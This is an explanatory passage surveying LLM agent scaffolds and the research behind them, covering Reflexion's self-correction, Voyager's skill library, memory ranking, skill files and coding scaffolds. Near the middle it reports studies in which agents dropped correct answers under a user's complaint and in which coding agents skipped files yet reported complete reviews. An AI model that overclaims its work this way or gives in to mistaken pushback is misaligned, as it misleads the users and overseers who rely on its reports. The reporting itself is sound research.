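The agent keeps only one note in coding tasks and three in the others, so the prompt stays short. The design relies on failed attempts doing no lasting harm. In the household game ALFWorld, the program resets the house before each attempt, but an agent that has ordered the wrong laptop can't start over as easily.

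### Two rounds on one function

For coding tasks, the model writes up to six tests of its own. Suppose it has to write a function that returns the three cheapest laptops that are in stock and within a budget. Its first attempt might be:

```
def pick_three(laptops, budget):
    affordable = [x for x in laptops if x["price"] < budget]
    return affordable[:3]
```

The program runs the tests, and two fail. One expects a $900 laptop to qualify under a $900 budget, and the other expects the cheapest laptop to come first. The model then writes a note:

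```
I left out laptops that cost exactly the budget, and I took the
first three on the list instead of the cheapest three. I should
use <= and sort by price before cutting the list.
```

The next prompt contains the first function, the test results and the note, followed by an instruction to write the function again. The second attempt follows the note:

```
def pick_three(laptops, budget):
    affordable = [x for x in laptops if x["price"] <= budget]
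    return sorted(affordable, key=lambda x: x["price"])[:3]
```

Now every test passes and the loop ends, but the function still ignores whether a laptop is in stock. If the model also left that requirement out of the tests it wrote, the agent submits the incorrect function.

### The original results

Shinn and colleagues measured how often this happens. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and the last column gives the share of functions that passed the model's own tests but were wrong:

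| Problems | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion with GPT-4 | Wrong despite passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | – |

Reflexion helped most on HumanEval in Python, where functions that passed the tests were almost always correct. On MBPP in Python, it did slightly worse than a single attempt. The MBPP tests passed some incorrect functions, and 59% of the functions they failed were correct. On LeetCode, Reflexion doubled the number of problems solved, but only from three to six.

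An ablation on the 50 Rust problems removed Reflexion's tests and notes one at a time. GPT-4 solved 30 problems in one attempt, and full Reflexion solved 34. With notes but no tests, the agent solved only 26, because it couldn't tell when a function was already right and kept editing it. With tests but no notes, it solved 30. This suggests that the agent needs both, although the differences are only eight and four problems.

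In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent with Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than ReAct alone. Simple code told the agent to write a reflection whenever it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised the accuracy of GPT-4 in a ReAct loop from 39% to 51%. To test whether the reflections helped, Shinn and colleagues also gave an agent its previous attempt without a reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points.

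Reflexion did not always help. On WebShop, the agent showed no improvement after four rounds and its notes were unhelpful, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment. StarChat-beta, a weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

Two of these experiments gave the agent a success signal that it might not have in real use. ALFWorld signals when a task is complete. On HotpotQA, the program checked each answer against the official one and gave the agent the result. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

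Such a signal can also give the answer away when a question has only two possible answers. One question in the paper is whether the musician Jonny Craig or the musician Pete Doherty has been in more bands. After learning that "Pete Doherty" was incorrect, the model counted seven bands for each, a tie that favored neither, but it answered "Jonny Craig" and the program marked this as correct.

### What happens without the answer key

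Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much earlier results depended on such signals. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. In one version, an answer key stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests were HotpotQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge):

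| Model and test | First answer | Corrected with answer key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

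Every score rose when the answer key was used, and only then. Some of the drops without it were small. GPT-4's fall from 82% to 80% on CommonsenseQA amounts to four questions, because it answered only 200. The wording of the request also mattered. Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, it lost only half a point on GSM8K.

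Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to earlier work. First, self-correction requires extra model calls, which could instead be used to generate independent answers for a majority vote. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%. Second, some earlier gains came from requirements that appeared only in the request for a revision. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model's initial answers scored higher than the corrected answers had in the earlier work, and self-correction then lowered the score.

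Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that relied on answer keys. This criticism applies to its HotpotQA result, but not to its coding results, where the agent wrote and ran its own tests. In the coding ablation, using notes without tests reduced the number of solved problems from 30 to 26, which supports their main point. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale training in self-correction.

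### When a second look helps newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a less negative picture. A second look without new evidence can help when answers are easy to check, or when the first answers are often wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains the second condition. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

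Δ = (1 − a)r − ah

Let a be the agent's accuracy before revision, r the fraction of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h the fraction of right answers that it makes wrong. With an answer key, the agent revises only wrong answers, so h is zero and revision can't lower the score. Without a key, revision helps only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). At 60% accuracy, r has to be more than 1.5 times h. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times h, so a strong model can lose accuracy even if it corrects many of its mistakes.

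One of Zhang's examples falls just short of this threshold. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length, first answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 errors but made 31 correct answers wrong, for a net loss of four. The ratio r/h was about 10.7 and needed to exceed 12.3 for revision to help. Many of the model's reasoning texts hit a length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, started at about 80% and gained 6.5 points from revision.

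Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Some of the gains may come from models writing their answers more clearly the second time rather than correcting them, because Zhang counts an answer that the program can't read as wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated the two effects. Revision raised the GSM8K score of one model, Hy3, by 8 points, but Hy3 never changed its answer when its first and revised answers were both readable.

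In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains on a task with easily checked answers. The model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula came out true. Such a combination can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of the five models spoiled more than 2.1% of the answers. On reasoning questions that were harder to check, the models spoiled up to 13%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote, so Huang and colleagues' objection about the extra computation still applies.

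Models trained to reason at length often check their work before they reply, which leaves less for a separate critique to do. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight such models on mathematics problems. After a model first reached an answer, over 90% of its further checks left that answer unchanged. These checks took up 17% to 48% of the text and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The study didn't count checks made before a model reached an answer, so it probably understates the value of checking overall.

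Training on text that contains these checks still helped. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on worked solutions with different amounts of checking. Final accuracy was about 4 points higher with the most checking than with the least. Unexpectedly, nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

Other researchers train models to judge answers directly. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to tell whether their own trajectories are correct, so the developers added self-verification to the training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that such training made models much better at catching and correcting their errors, while training them only to produce answers helped little.

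A more specific request can help without any training. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) asked four Gemini models to list the claims behind a draft answer, rate their confidence in each, and re-check the weakest. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose by 4 to 5 points for three of the models and by 1 point for the strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon.

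Agents can also use a review to look for evidence they missed. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had thirteen frontier models choose between designs for a computing system, using a simulator with a hidden flaw, and then asked each model to review its choice without any new results. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its 174 choices and changed 10 from right to wrong, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 from right to wrong. Sol had read the flawed code in only 4% of its first turns but in 80% of cases by the end of the review, so part of its improvement may have come from reading the code.

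### Four sources of feedback

| Source | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's opinion | More thought about the evidence it already has | Errors that come from its own misunderstanding |
| A second model's opinion | Different training and sometimes different information | Errors that both models make |
| A test or error message | A fact about what happened when the program ran | Requirements that no test covers |
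| A person | Knowledge of what the user wants | Faults the person can't see, or doesn't recognise |

Models usually overestimate the quality of their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review code changes written by the same model for 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its changes an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident, but GPT's estimates fell about equally for correct and incorrect changes, so it got no better at telling them apart. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a record of their earlier successes and failures, and all remained somewhat overconfident.

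A second model helps if it has information the first lacks, like the shopping model that advised AutoGPT on WebShop. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work began, whether a task would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. A reviewing model can also reject good work. In a 2026 study by Jin and Chen, cited by Hwang and colleagues, asking models to explain and fix code could make them reject more correct programs.

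Agents can learn things from tests and error messages that they can't work out by thinking longer. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 set up 110 fluid simulations. It succeeded in 106, whether or not it was told to reflect before running the solver. When they limited it to two runs of the simulation tools per case instead of ten, it succeeded in only 79. Some cases need more than two runs even if the agent makes no mistakes, so having fewer chances to fix mistakes explains only part of the drop.

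But a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of models that turn written problems into mathematical ones, reports that error messages address only 21% to 31% of failures. On one difficult set of tasks, 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs produced a solution, but only 0.5% described the problem correctly.

A person can catch such a misunderstanding, for example by pointing out that the laptop is for office work. But people also make mistakes, and agents often go along with them. Bui had a simulated user complain about 75 correct reports, and the agents spoiled 41 of them. When the user pointed out real faults in another 25 reports, the agents fixed 24.

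Bui's remedy resembles a Reflexion note written in advance. Before reading the complaint, the agent records its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each. Agents that did this spoiled only 9 correct reports and still fixed 23 of the faulty ones. When they wrote the record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 34 correct reports.

People also depend on what the agent tells them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked coding agents to review every file in a set. The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the omission. A user who reads only the report would have no reason to ask about the skipped files.

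## Voyager: an agent that chooses its next task and saves the code that worked

Reflexion's notes help an agent retry a task that a person has chosen. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, chooses its own tasks and saves its solutions for use in later ones. Minecraft has no set goal. Players gather materials and make tools, and better tools let them reach rarer materials. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible.

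Voyager doesn't look at the screen. It receives the game's state as text and acts by writing short JavaScript programs that control the character. Separate prompts to GPT-4 propose a task, write the code and judge the result, and a library stores the programs that worked, which the paper calls skills:

```
repeat:
    task = propose(state, completed tasks, failed tasks)
    repeat at most 4 times:
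        skills = the five closest entries in the library
        code   = write(task, skills, last code, feedback, critique)
        state, feedback = run(code)
        success, critique = judge(task, state)
        if success: leave the inner loop
    if success: save code, add task to completed tasks
    else: add task to failed tasks
```

Voyager proposes one task at a time instead of keeping a queue as BabyAGI does. Its task proposer receives the character's inventory and surroundings, along with the lists of completed and failed tasks, and returns a task that should be new but not too hard. A failure can therefore change the next proposal, and the proposer can suggest a failed task again once the character has better tools. To keep the first proposals simple, the scaffold leaves some of the state out of early prompts. For example, it adds health and hunger only after 15 completed tasks.

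### One task, from proposal to stored skill

Suppose the character is standing next to a crafting table with three cobblestones and one oak log. The task proposer might return:

```
Reasoning: You have stone and wood but no shovel.
Task: Craft 1 stone shovel
```

GPT-3.5, which is cheaper, adds some general advice on the task. The scaffold uses this advice and recent game messages to search the library by embedding, then gives the code writer the five closest skills. Its first program might be too simple:

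```
async function craftStoneShovel(bot) {
    await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
}
```

The scaffold runs the program, and the game's reply explains the failure: "I cannot make stone_shovel because I need: 2 more stick". The critic, the prompt that judges results, receives the task and the character's state after the run:

```
{
    "reasoning": "There is no stone shovel in the inventory.",
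    "success": false,
    "critique": "Make planks from the log, then sticks, then the shovel."
}
```

The next prompt to the code writer contains the old program, the game's message and the critique. The new program makes the missing parts first:

```
async function craftStoneShovel(bot) {
    const sticks = bot.inventory.count(mcData.itemsByName.stick.id);
    if (sticks < 2) {
        await craftItem(bot, "oak_planks", 1);
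        await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
    }
    await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
}
```

The inventory now contains a stone shovel, and the critic returns "success": true. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function, and the scaffold stores the code under the embedding of that description. When a later task involves digging, the code writer can call *craftStoneShovel* instead of working out the recipe again.

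### Voyager against ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT

Wang and colleagues adapted three earlier designs to Minecraft and told them to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting. The tool columns give the average number of rounds before the agent made its first tool of each kind:

| Agent | Different items in each run | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
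|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | – | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run |

Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT and travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents. The Reflexion agent had the same critic and error messages as Voyager, but it never found more than five items. It had no component to turn its vague objective into a suitable next task.

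The AutoGPT averages should be treated with some caution. The paper reports a mean of 135 and a standard deviation of 103 across three runs, which is impossible if every run stayed within the limit of 160, so at least one probably exceeded it. The paper also credits all three runs with an iron tool, but the items listed for the first run include no pickaxe, axe or similar tool. These problems are unlikely to change the ranking because the gap in speed is so large.

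The library made little difference to the first three kinds of tool. Its value was clearer in a second test, which put the character in a new world with an empty inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library it succeeded in 11 but took 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly saved time. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

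GPT-4 split these tasks into subgoals for both agents, so Voyager's task proposer can't have caused the gap between 11 successes and none. Much of the gap is probably due to the critic, which the AutoGPT version lacked. That version counted a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error, even if the code produced nothing.

### Which removal hurt most

Replacing the task proposer with random choices caused the largest drop in the number of items Voyager found, 93%. Removing the critic cut the number by 73%. Without the library, the agent tended to stop finding new items later in the run. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code instead of GPT-4, the agent found less than a fifth as many items.

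Random choice did so badly because Minecraft's items depend on one another. An agent that tries to make a diamond sword before it has a pickaxe wastes four rounds and learns little. The comparison was harsh, though, because the random version drew from 101 items without considering what the character already had. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed list of ten steps towards a diamond, which did worse than the task proposer but wasn't meant to produce many different items. The experiment shows that task order matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that a model has to choose the order.

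Without the critic, the agent received no critiques and used four rounds on every task because it couldn't detect when it had finished. At that rate, 160 rounds cover only 40 tasks. Models often evaluate their own answers poorly when they have no new evidence, but Voyager's critic reads an inventory that comes from the game.

### How Generative Agents ranks its memories

Voyager finds skills by similarity alone. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill was among the first five results 96.5% of the time. *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village whose inhabitants plan their days and talk to each other, has a different memory. Each inhabitant keeps a log of observations in plain text, and the program ranks them with this formula:

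score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each memory when the program stores it. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. The program rescales each measure across the memories so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all 1.

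Suppose an agent that is choosing a laptop has three memories, with these values before and after rescaling:

| Memory | Hours since last use | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget is $900 | 100 | 0.61 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Laptop B is sold out | 2 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 5 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 2.27 |
| The shop's page loaded slowly | 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 1.00 |

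The budget memory ranks second, despite being the most important and most relevant, because rescaling turned a drop of only 0.39 in its recency into a full point. If the prompt had room for only one memory, the model would not receive the budget.

Voyager can ignore the age of its saved code because a Minecraft recipe that works today will also work next week, whereas a laptop's price may change. It also saves only code that has passed a check, while the village program stores all observations and the conclusions the model draws from them. Text, however, can record a user's budget or a change of plan, which doesn't fit naturally in a library of procedures. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that retrieve past entries still use the village program's scoring scheme.

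### When the critic approves bad code

Voyager's critic can judge success from text such as the inventory, but an agent that buys laptops has no similar record of whether it chose well. Even in Minecraft, the prompt for proposing tasks rules out building and placing things, because the critic couldn't confirm the result from text. When people watched the screen and acted as the critic, Voyager could build a house. *VoyagerVision* (2025) later added visual input.

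Even with the exact game state, the critic can wrongly accept a task, because it receives only the state after the program has run. In one example in its prompt, "Kill 1 zombie" counts as complete because the inventory contains rotten flesh, which zombies drop, but the flesh could have come from an earlier zombie. The critic also accepts any eating task if the hunger bar is full, even if it was full before the program started.

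A successful run also tests only the parts of a program that it used. One of the five stored skills printed in the paper, *craftWoodenPlanks*, has a bug. If the character has no logs, the function mines one, but it then chooses the type of plank from its earlier search, which found no logs, and tries to craft an item with no name. The function works if the character already has a log, so the critic could easily have approved it. Every later program that calls it would have the same bug.

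Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what such errors cost. Three agents began with a small memory of past solutions and retrieved similar ones for each new task. The table shows how often they succeeded under different rules for adding their own solutions:

| Solutions added | Questions about hospital records | Predicting a car's path | Identifying network attacks |
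|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing only the solutions a model approved, the closest match to Voyager's critic, worked clearly better than storing all of them. But on the driving task it was still worse than adding no new solutions. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to copy the stored solution, including its mistakes.

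Deleting a bad entry may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a faulty rule affects the trajectories of later runs, and the agent may derive the same rule from them again. Their agent stores trajectories and their outcomes, writes new guidance for each task when needed, and then discards it. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, this did better than storing trajectories, rules or both for direct reuse. The trajectories can still contain the error, so this doesn't completely remove the problem.

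A stored solution can also be correct but too specific to reuse. Voyager prompts its model to write generic functions, yet its published skills include *mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0*. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined LEGO-Prover, which saves small proved statements for use in later mathematical proofs. In its published logs, statements were rarely reused verbatim, and none was reused more than once.

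### Skill files in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a file format for a similar idea. A skill is a folder of instructions and, optionally, scripts that an agent opens when a task requires it. Anthropic made the format an open standard that December, and Willison (2025), who blogs about AI tools, reported that OpenAI added skills to the Codex documentation within days. People can write skills, so a skill collection, unlike Voyager's library, need not come from the agent's own successes.

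*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks. Skills that people had chosen carefully raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. Success rates rose by 18 to 19 percentage points on tasks with one to three skills, but by only 10 on tasks with four or more.

When agents wrote the skills themselves, three of these combinations scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below their results with no skills. This result may not apply to Voyager, because the agents had to write the skills before attempting the task, whereas Voyager saves code after it has worked. Many of the agents also never opened the skill files. One agent did open a skill, which contained an instruction to convert units from millimetres, and ran the attached script without questioning it. Its answer was off by a factor of 1,000. The test's maintainers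 later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example is better evidence of uncritical reuse than of a mistake.

A large library is also harder to search than Voyager's. Liu, Ji and colleagues collected about 34,000 public skills for *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 55.4% of attempts when it was required to load the right skills, and in 40.1% when it had to find them in the collection. When the collection didn't contain the right skills, it succeeded in 38.4%, only three points more than with no skills. Two weaker models did slightly worse with the skills they found than with none.

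Rewriting skills without testing them gradually removes what made them useful. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models revised expert skills thirty times without seeing any results. Only 23.1% of the details that the models wouldn't have written themselves survived, and performance fell. Feedback from actual runs can have the opposite effect. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the models that improved most with feedback also wrote more new code, up to 24% of the lines in their programs, while weaker models mostly recombined the skills they were given.

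## mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code: a minimal and a full coding scaffold

Voyager writes programs to act in a game, while a coding agent usually writes code to change a large existing codebase. Scaffolds for coding agents vary widely in size. mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, a command line, and its agent class has about 100 lines of Python. Claude Code had 18 tools in December 2025, according to *Claude Code Tools* (2025). By September 2026, Anthropic's *Tools reference* listed more than 40, though many appear only in certain kinds of session.

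### From special tools to a single shell

The Princeton and Stanford researchers who wrote mini-SWE-agent had built a more elaborate scaffold, SWE-agent, in 2024. They also made SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from public code repositories. They designed SWE-agent on the principle that a model needs its own interface instead of the command line that suits people. A person can skim a 3,000-line file, but a model that prints it all fills its context. SWE-agent's file viewer therefore showed about 100 lines at a time, and its edit command rejected changes that broke the code's syntax. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that redesigning this interface can substantially raise an agent's score without changing the model.

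A year later, the same group removed nearly all of these tools in mini-swe-agent. *The minimal AI software engineering agent* explains that models had become capable enough to do without most of them, and reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Fan and colleagues, which also found that capable models do as well with only a shell, and at lower cost. These results don't refute the original principle, because a model from 2024 may have needed help that a later one doesn't.

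The group also wanted a small scaffold for comparing models. SWE-bench runs a leaderboard on which every model works inside mini-SWE-agent, so a difference in score is easier to attribute to the model.

The loop is short:

```
messages = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    reply    = model(messages)
    messages = messages + reply
    if reply has no valid command:
        messages = messages + error message
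    else:
        output   = run the command in a new process
        if output begins with the finishing phrase: stop
        messages = messages + output
```

mini-SWE-agent extracts the command from the model's text, so it also works with models that don't support function calling (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). Limits on steps or cost can also end the run.

mini-SWE-agent runs every command in a fresh process, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. To run tests in another folder, the model has to change folders and start the tests in the same command. Using fresh processes also prevents one command from leaving the shell stuck for later ones. Moving the agent into a sandbox requires changing only the function that runs commands.

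The history is equally plain. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the procedure C that builds the context simply returns everything so far. The saved trajectory is therefore identical to what the model received, which makes a failed run easy to investigate. But the history also grows until it no longer fits. If a context window holds W tokens, the instructions and task take up s, and each step adds d on average, the run can last about

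n = (W − s) / d

steps. With a window of 200,000 tokens, 5,000 at the start and 1,500 per step, that is 130 steps. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so the run then ends, whether or not the bug is fixed.

Rombaut goes too far in taking this as confirmation that an agent needs compaction for anything beyond trivial tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real repairs, and mini-SWE-agent completes most of them without compaction. Compaction matters for longer jobs.

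### The parts of Claude Code

| Part | What it does | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns a file with line numbers, by default up to 25,000 tokens per call | One huge file filling the context |
| Edit | Replaces an exact piece of text with another | A change in the wrong place |
| Task list | Records steps and their status | A forgotten step |
| Compaction | Replaces a long history with a summary | A run that ends because the context window is full |
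| Sub-agents | Do side tasks in context windows of their own | Search results and logs crowding out the main task |
| CLAUDE.md | Stores the user's instructions, which the scaffold loads in every session | Rules that a summary drops or a new session lacks |
| Permission settings | Determine which actions need approval | A damaging command |
| Checkpoints | Save a copy of each file before an edit | A bad edit that is hard to undo |

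Claude Code runs the usual loop of tool calls and results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but the model chooses the order and can skip phases. For example, a question about the code may only require gathering context.

The file tools are typed, meaning they take named arguments of fixed types, which the scaffold can check before acting. Claude Code also has two search tools, Glob for file names and Grep for file contents. On macOS and Linux, it now leaves both out by default, and the model runs ordinary search commands through the Bash tool, as it would in mini-SWE-agent.

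Anthropic has also relaxed one of Claude Code's editing rules. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must read a file before they change it. Newer models can edit a file they haven't read if reading it wouldn't require the user's permission. So the full scaffold is also losing parts as models improve, although a company's design choices are weaker evidence than an experiment.

The permission settings range from Manual mode, in which Claude Code waits for approval before file edits and most shell commands, to Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. In the terminal, Claude Code now starts in Auto mode. Plan mode lets the model explore and propose changes without editing the source files. Checkpoints can restore files but can't reverse other changes, such as a deleted database record.

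### One bug in both scaffolds

Suppose a shop's website leaves out $900 laptops when a customer sets a limit of $900. One test fails, and the faulty line in *filters.py* reads `if price < budget:`. The two agents might fix it like this:

| Step | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | `pytest` | The Bash tool with `pytest` |
| Find the code | `grep -rn "budget" .` | The Bash tool with a similar search, or Grep on Windows |
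| Read it | `sed -n '30,50p' filters.py` | Read, with the file's path and a range of lines |
| Change it | `sed -i 's/price < budget/price <= budget/' filters.py` | Edit, with the old text and the new text |
| Run the tests again | `pytest` | The Bash tool with `pytest` |
| Finish | A command that prints the finishing phrase | A reply without a tool call |

The steps are nearly the same, and the main difference is in the edit. The *sed* command changes every matching line in the file. If another function correctly uses the same expression to find laptops *below* a price, the command breaks that function without warning. If the model gets the spacing wrong and nothing matches, *sed* changes nothing and still exits without an error.

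Claude Code's Edit tool catches both mistakes. The old text has to appear in the file exactly as written, and only once. If it appears twice, the edit fails until the model includes enough surrounding code to identify one place or asks the tool to replace every occurrence. Rombaut found similar exact-replacement tools in five of 13 open scaffolds and attributed their spread to models handling exact text more reliably than line numbers.

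In mini-SWE-agent, the final test run partly makes up for this. If *sed* changed nothing, the original test still fails and the model can try again, but if *sed* broke the second function, the agent finds out only if a test covers that function. A careful model would also print the changes before finishing, but the loop doesn't require it to. By default, neither loop requires the tests to pass before the run ends.

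### A to-do list that no code executes

For a larger job, such as changing how the whole shop handles prices, Claude Code can keep a to-do list. The model adds steps with the TaskCreate tool and changes a step's status or dependencies with TaskUpdate. It reads the list and chooses what to do, and it can depart from the written order. Unlike BabyAGI, Claude Code makes no separate prioritisation call, and no code takes the next item from the list.

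This removes BabyAGI's worst fault. Updating one task doesn't change the others, so "save a short report" can't disappear because the model failed to copy it. Finished tasks stay on the list with their status, so the agent is less likely to repeat them. However, the model marks its own tasks as complete, which doesn't prove that the work was done.

The task list may prove to be a temporary aid. Anthropic now provides the task tools by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. It says that newer models keep track of long work without a written checklist, and that the tools' definitions and reminders take up context. This fits Jung and Son's Battleship result, in which a stronger model did well without outside planning. Every model still has the task tools in background and cloud sessions, where the list also shows returning users what the agent has recorded as done.

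### Thirteen open scaffolds compared

mini-SWE-agent is one of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's source-code study. Claude Code isn't, because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without readable source code. Rombaut compared the scaffolds on 12 dimensions in three layers:

| Layer | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Control | The type of loop, who or what drives it, how the code implements it |
| Tools and environment | The set of tools, the format for edits, how the agent discovers tools, how it finds relevant code, how far it is isolated from the computer |
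| Resources | How the scaffold stores state, how it compacts history, which models it uses for which jobs, what it remembers between sessions |

He found five basic loops, including the ReAct loop. In a generate-test-repair loop, the scaffold tests a change and returns any errors to the model, as Aider does after each edit. A plan-execute loop, as in BabyCatAGI, writes the steps before carrying them out. In a multi-attempt loop, the agent starts over, perhaps with a different model, and a reviewer picks the best attempt. Tree search explores several possible next actions and can return to an earlier point. Only mini-SWE-agent and Agentless come close to using a single structure, and the other 11 scaffolds combine two or more loops.

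The number of tools ranges from none in Aider to 37 kinds of action in Moatless Tools, of which a typical session uses about 15. The agents differ less in what they can do than these counts suggest. Every scaffold in which the model directs the work lets it read, search, edit and run code, and mini-SWE-agent provides all four through its shell. Extra tools mostly change how much the scaffold can check and restrict what the model does. For instance, Prometheus gives the model only a command runner while it verifies a fix, and AutoCodeRover gives it eight search tools and no way to edit while it looks for a bug.

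### Agentless and the fixed sequence

Agentless has no autonomous loop. Its ten stages are separate scripts that pass files to one another, and each call to the model starts without a conversation history. For the laptop bug, one call would pick out *filters.py* from the project's files, another would narrow the search to a function, and a third to specific lines. The program would then request candidate repairs independently, 20 by default, and choose among them by majority vote.

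In this design, the model never runs commands, so the agent can't repeat a search forever or run a dangerous command. The agent also keeps no history that could outgrow the context window. If the code for a single call is too long, the program drops the lowest-ranked files and shortens functions to their opening lines.

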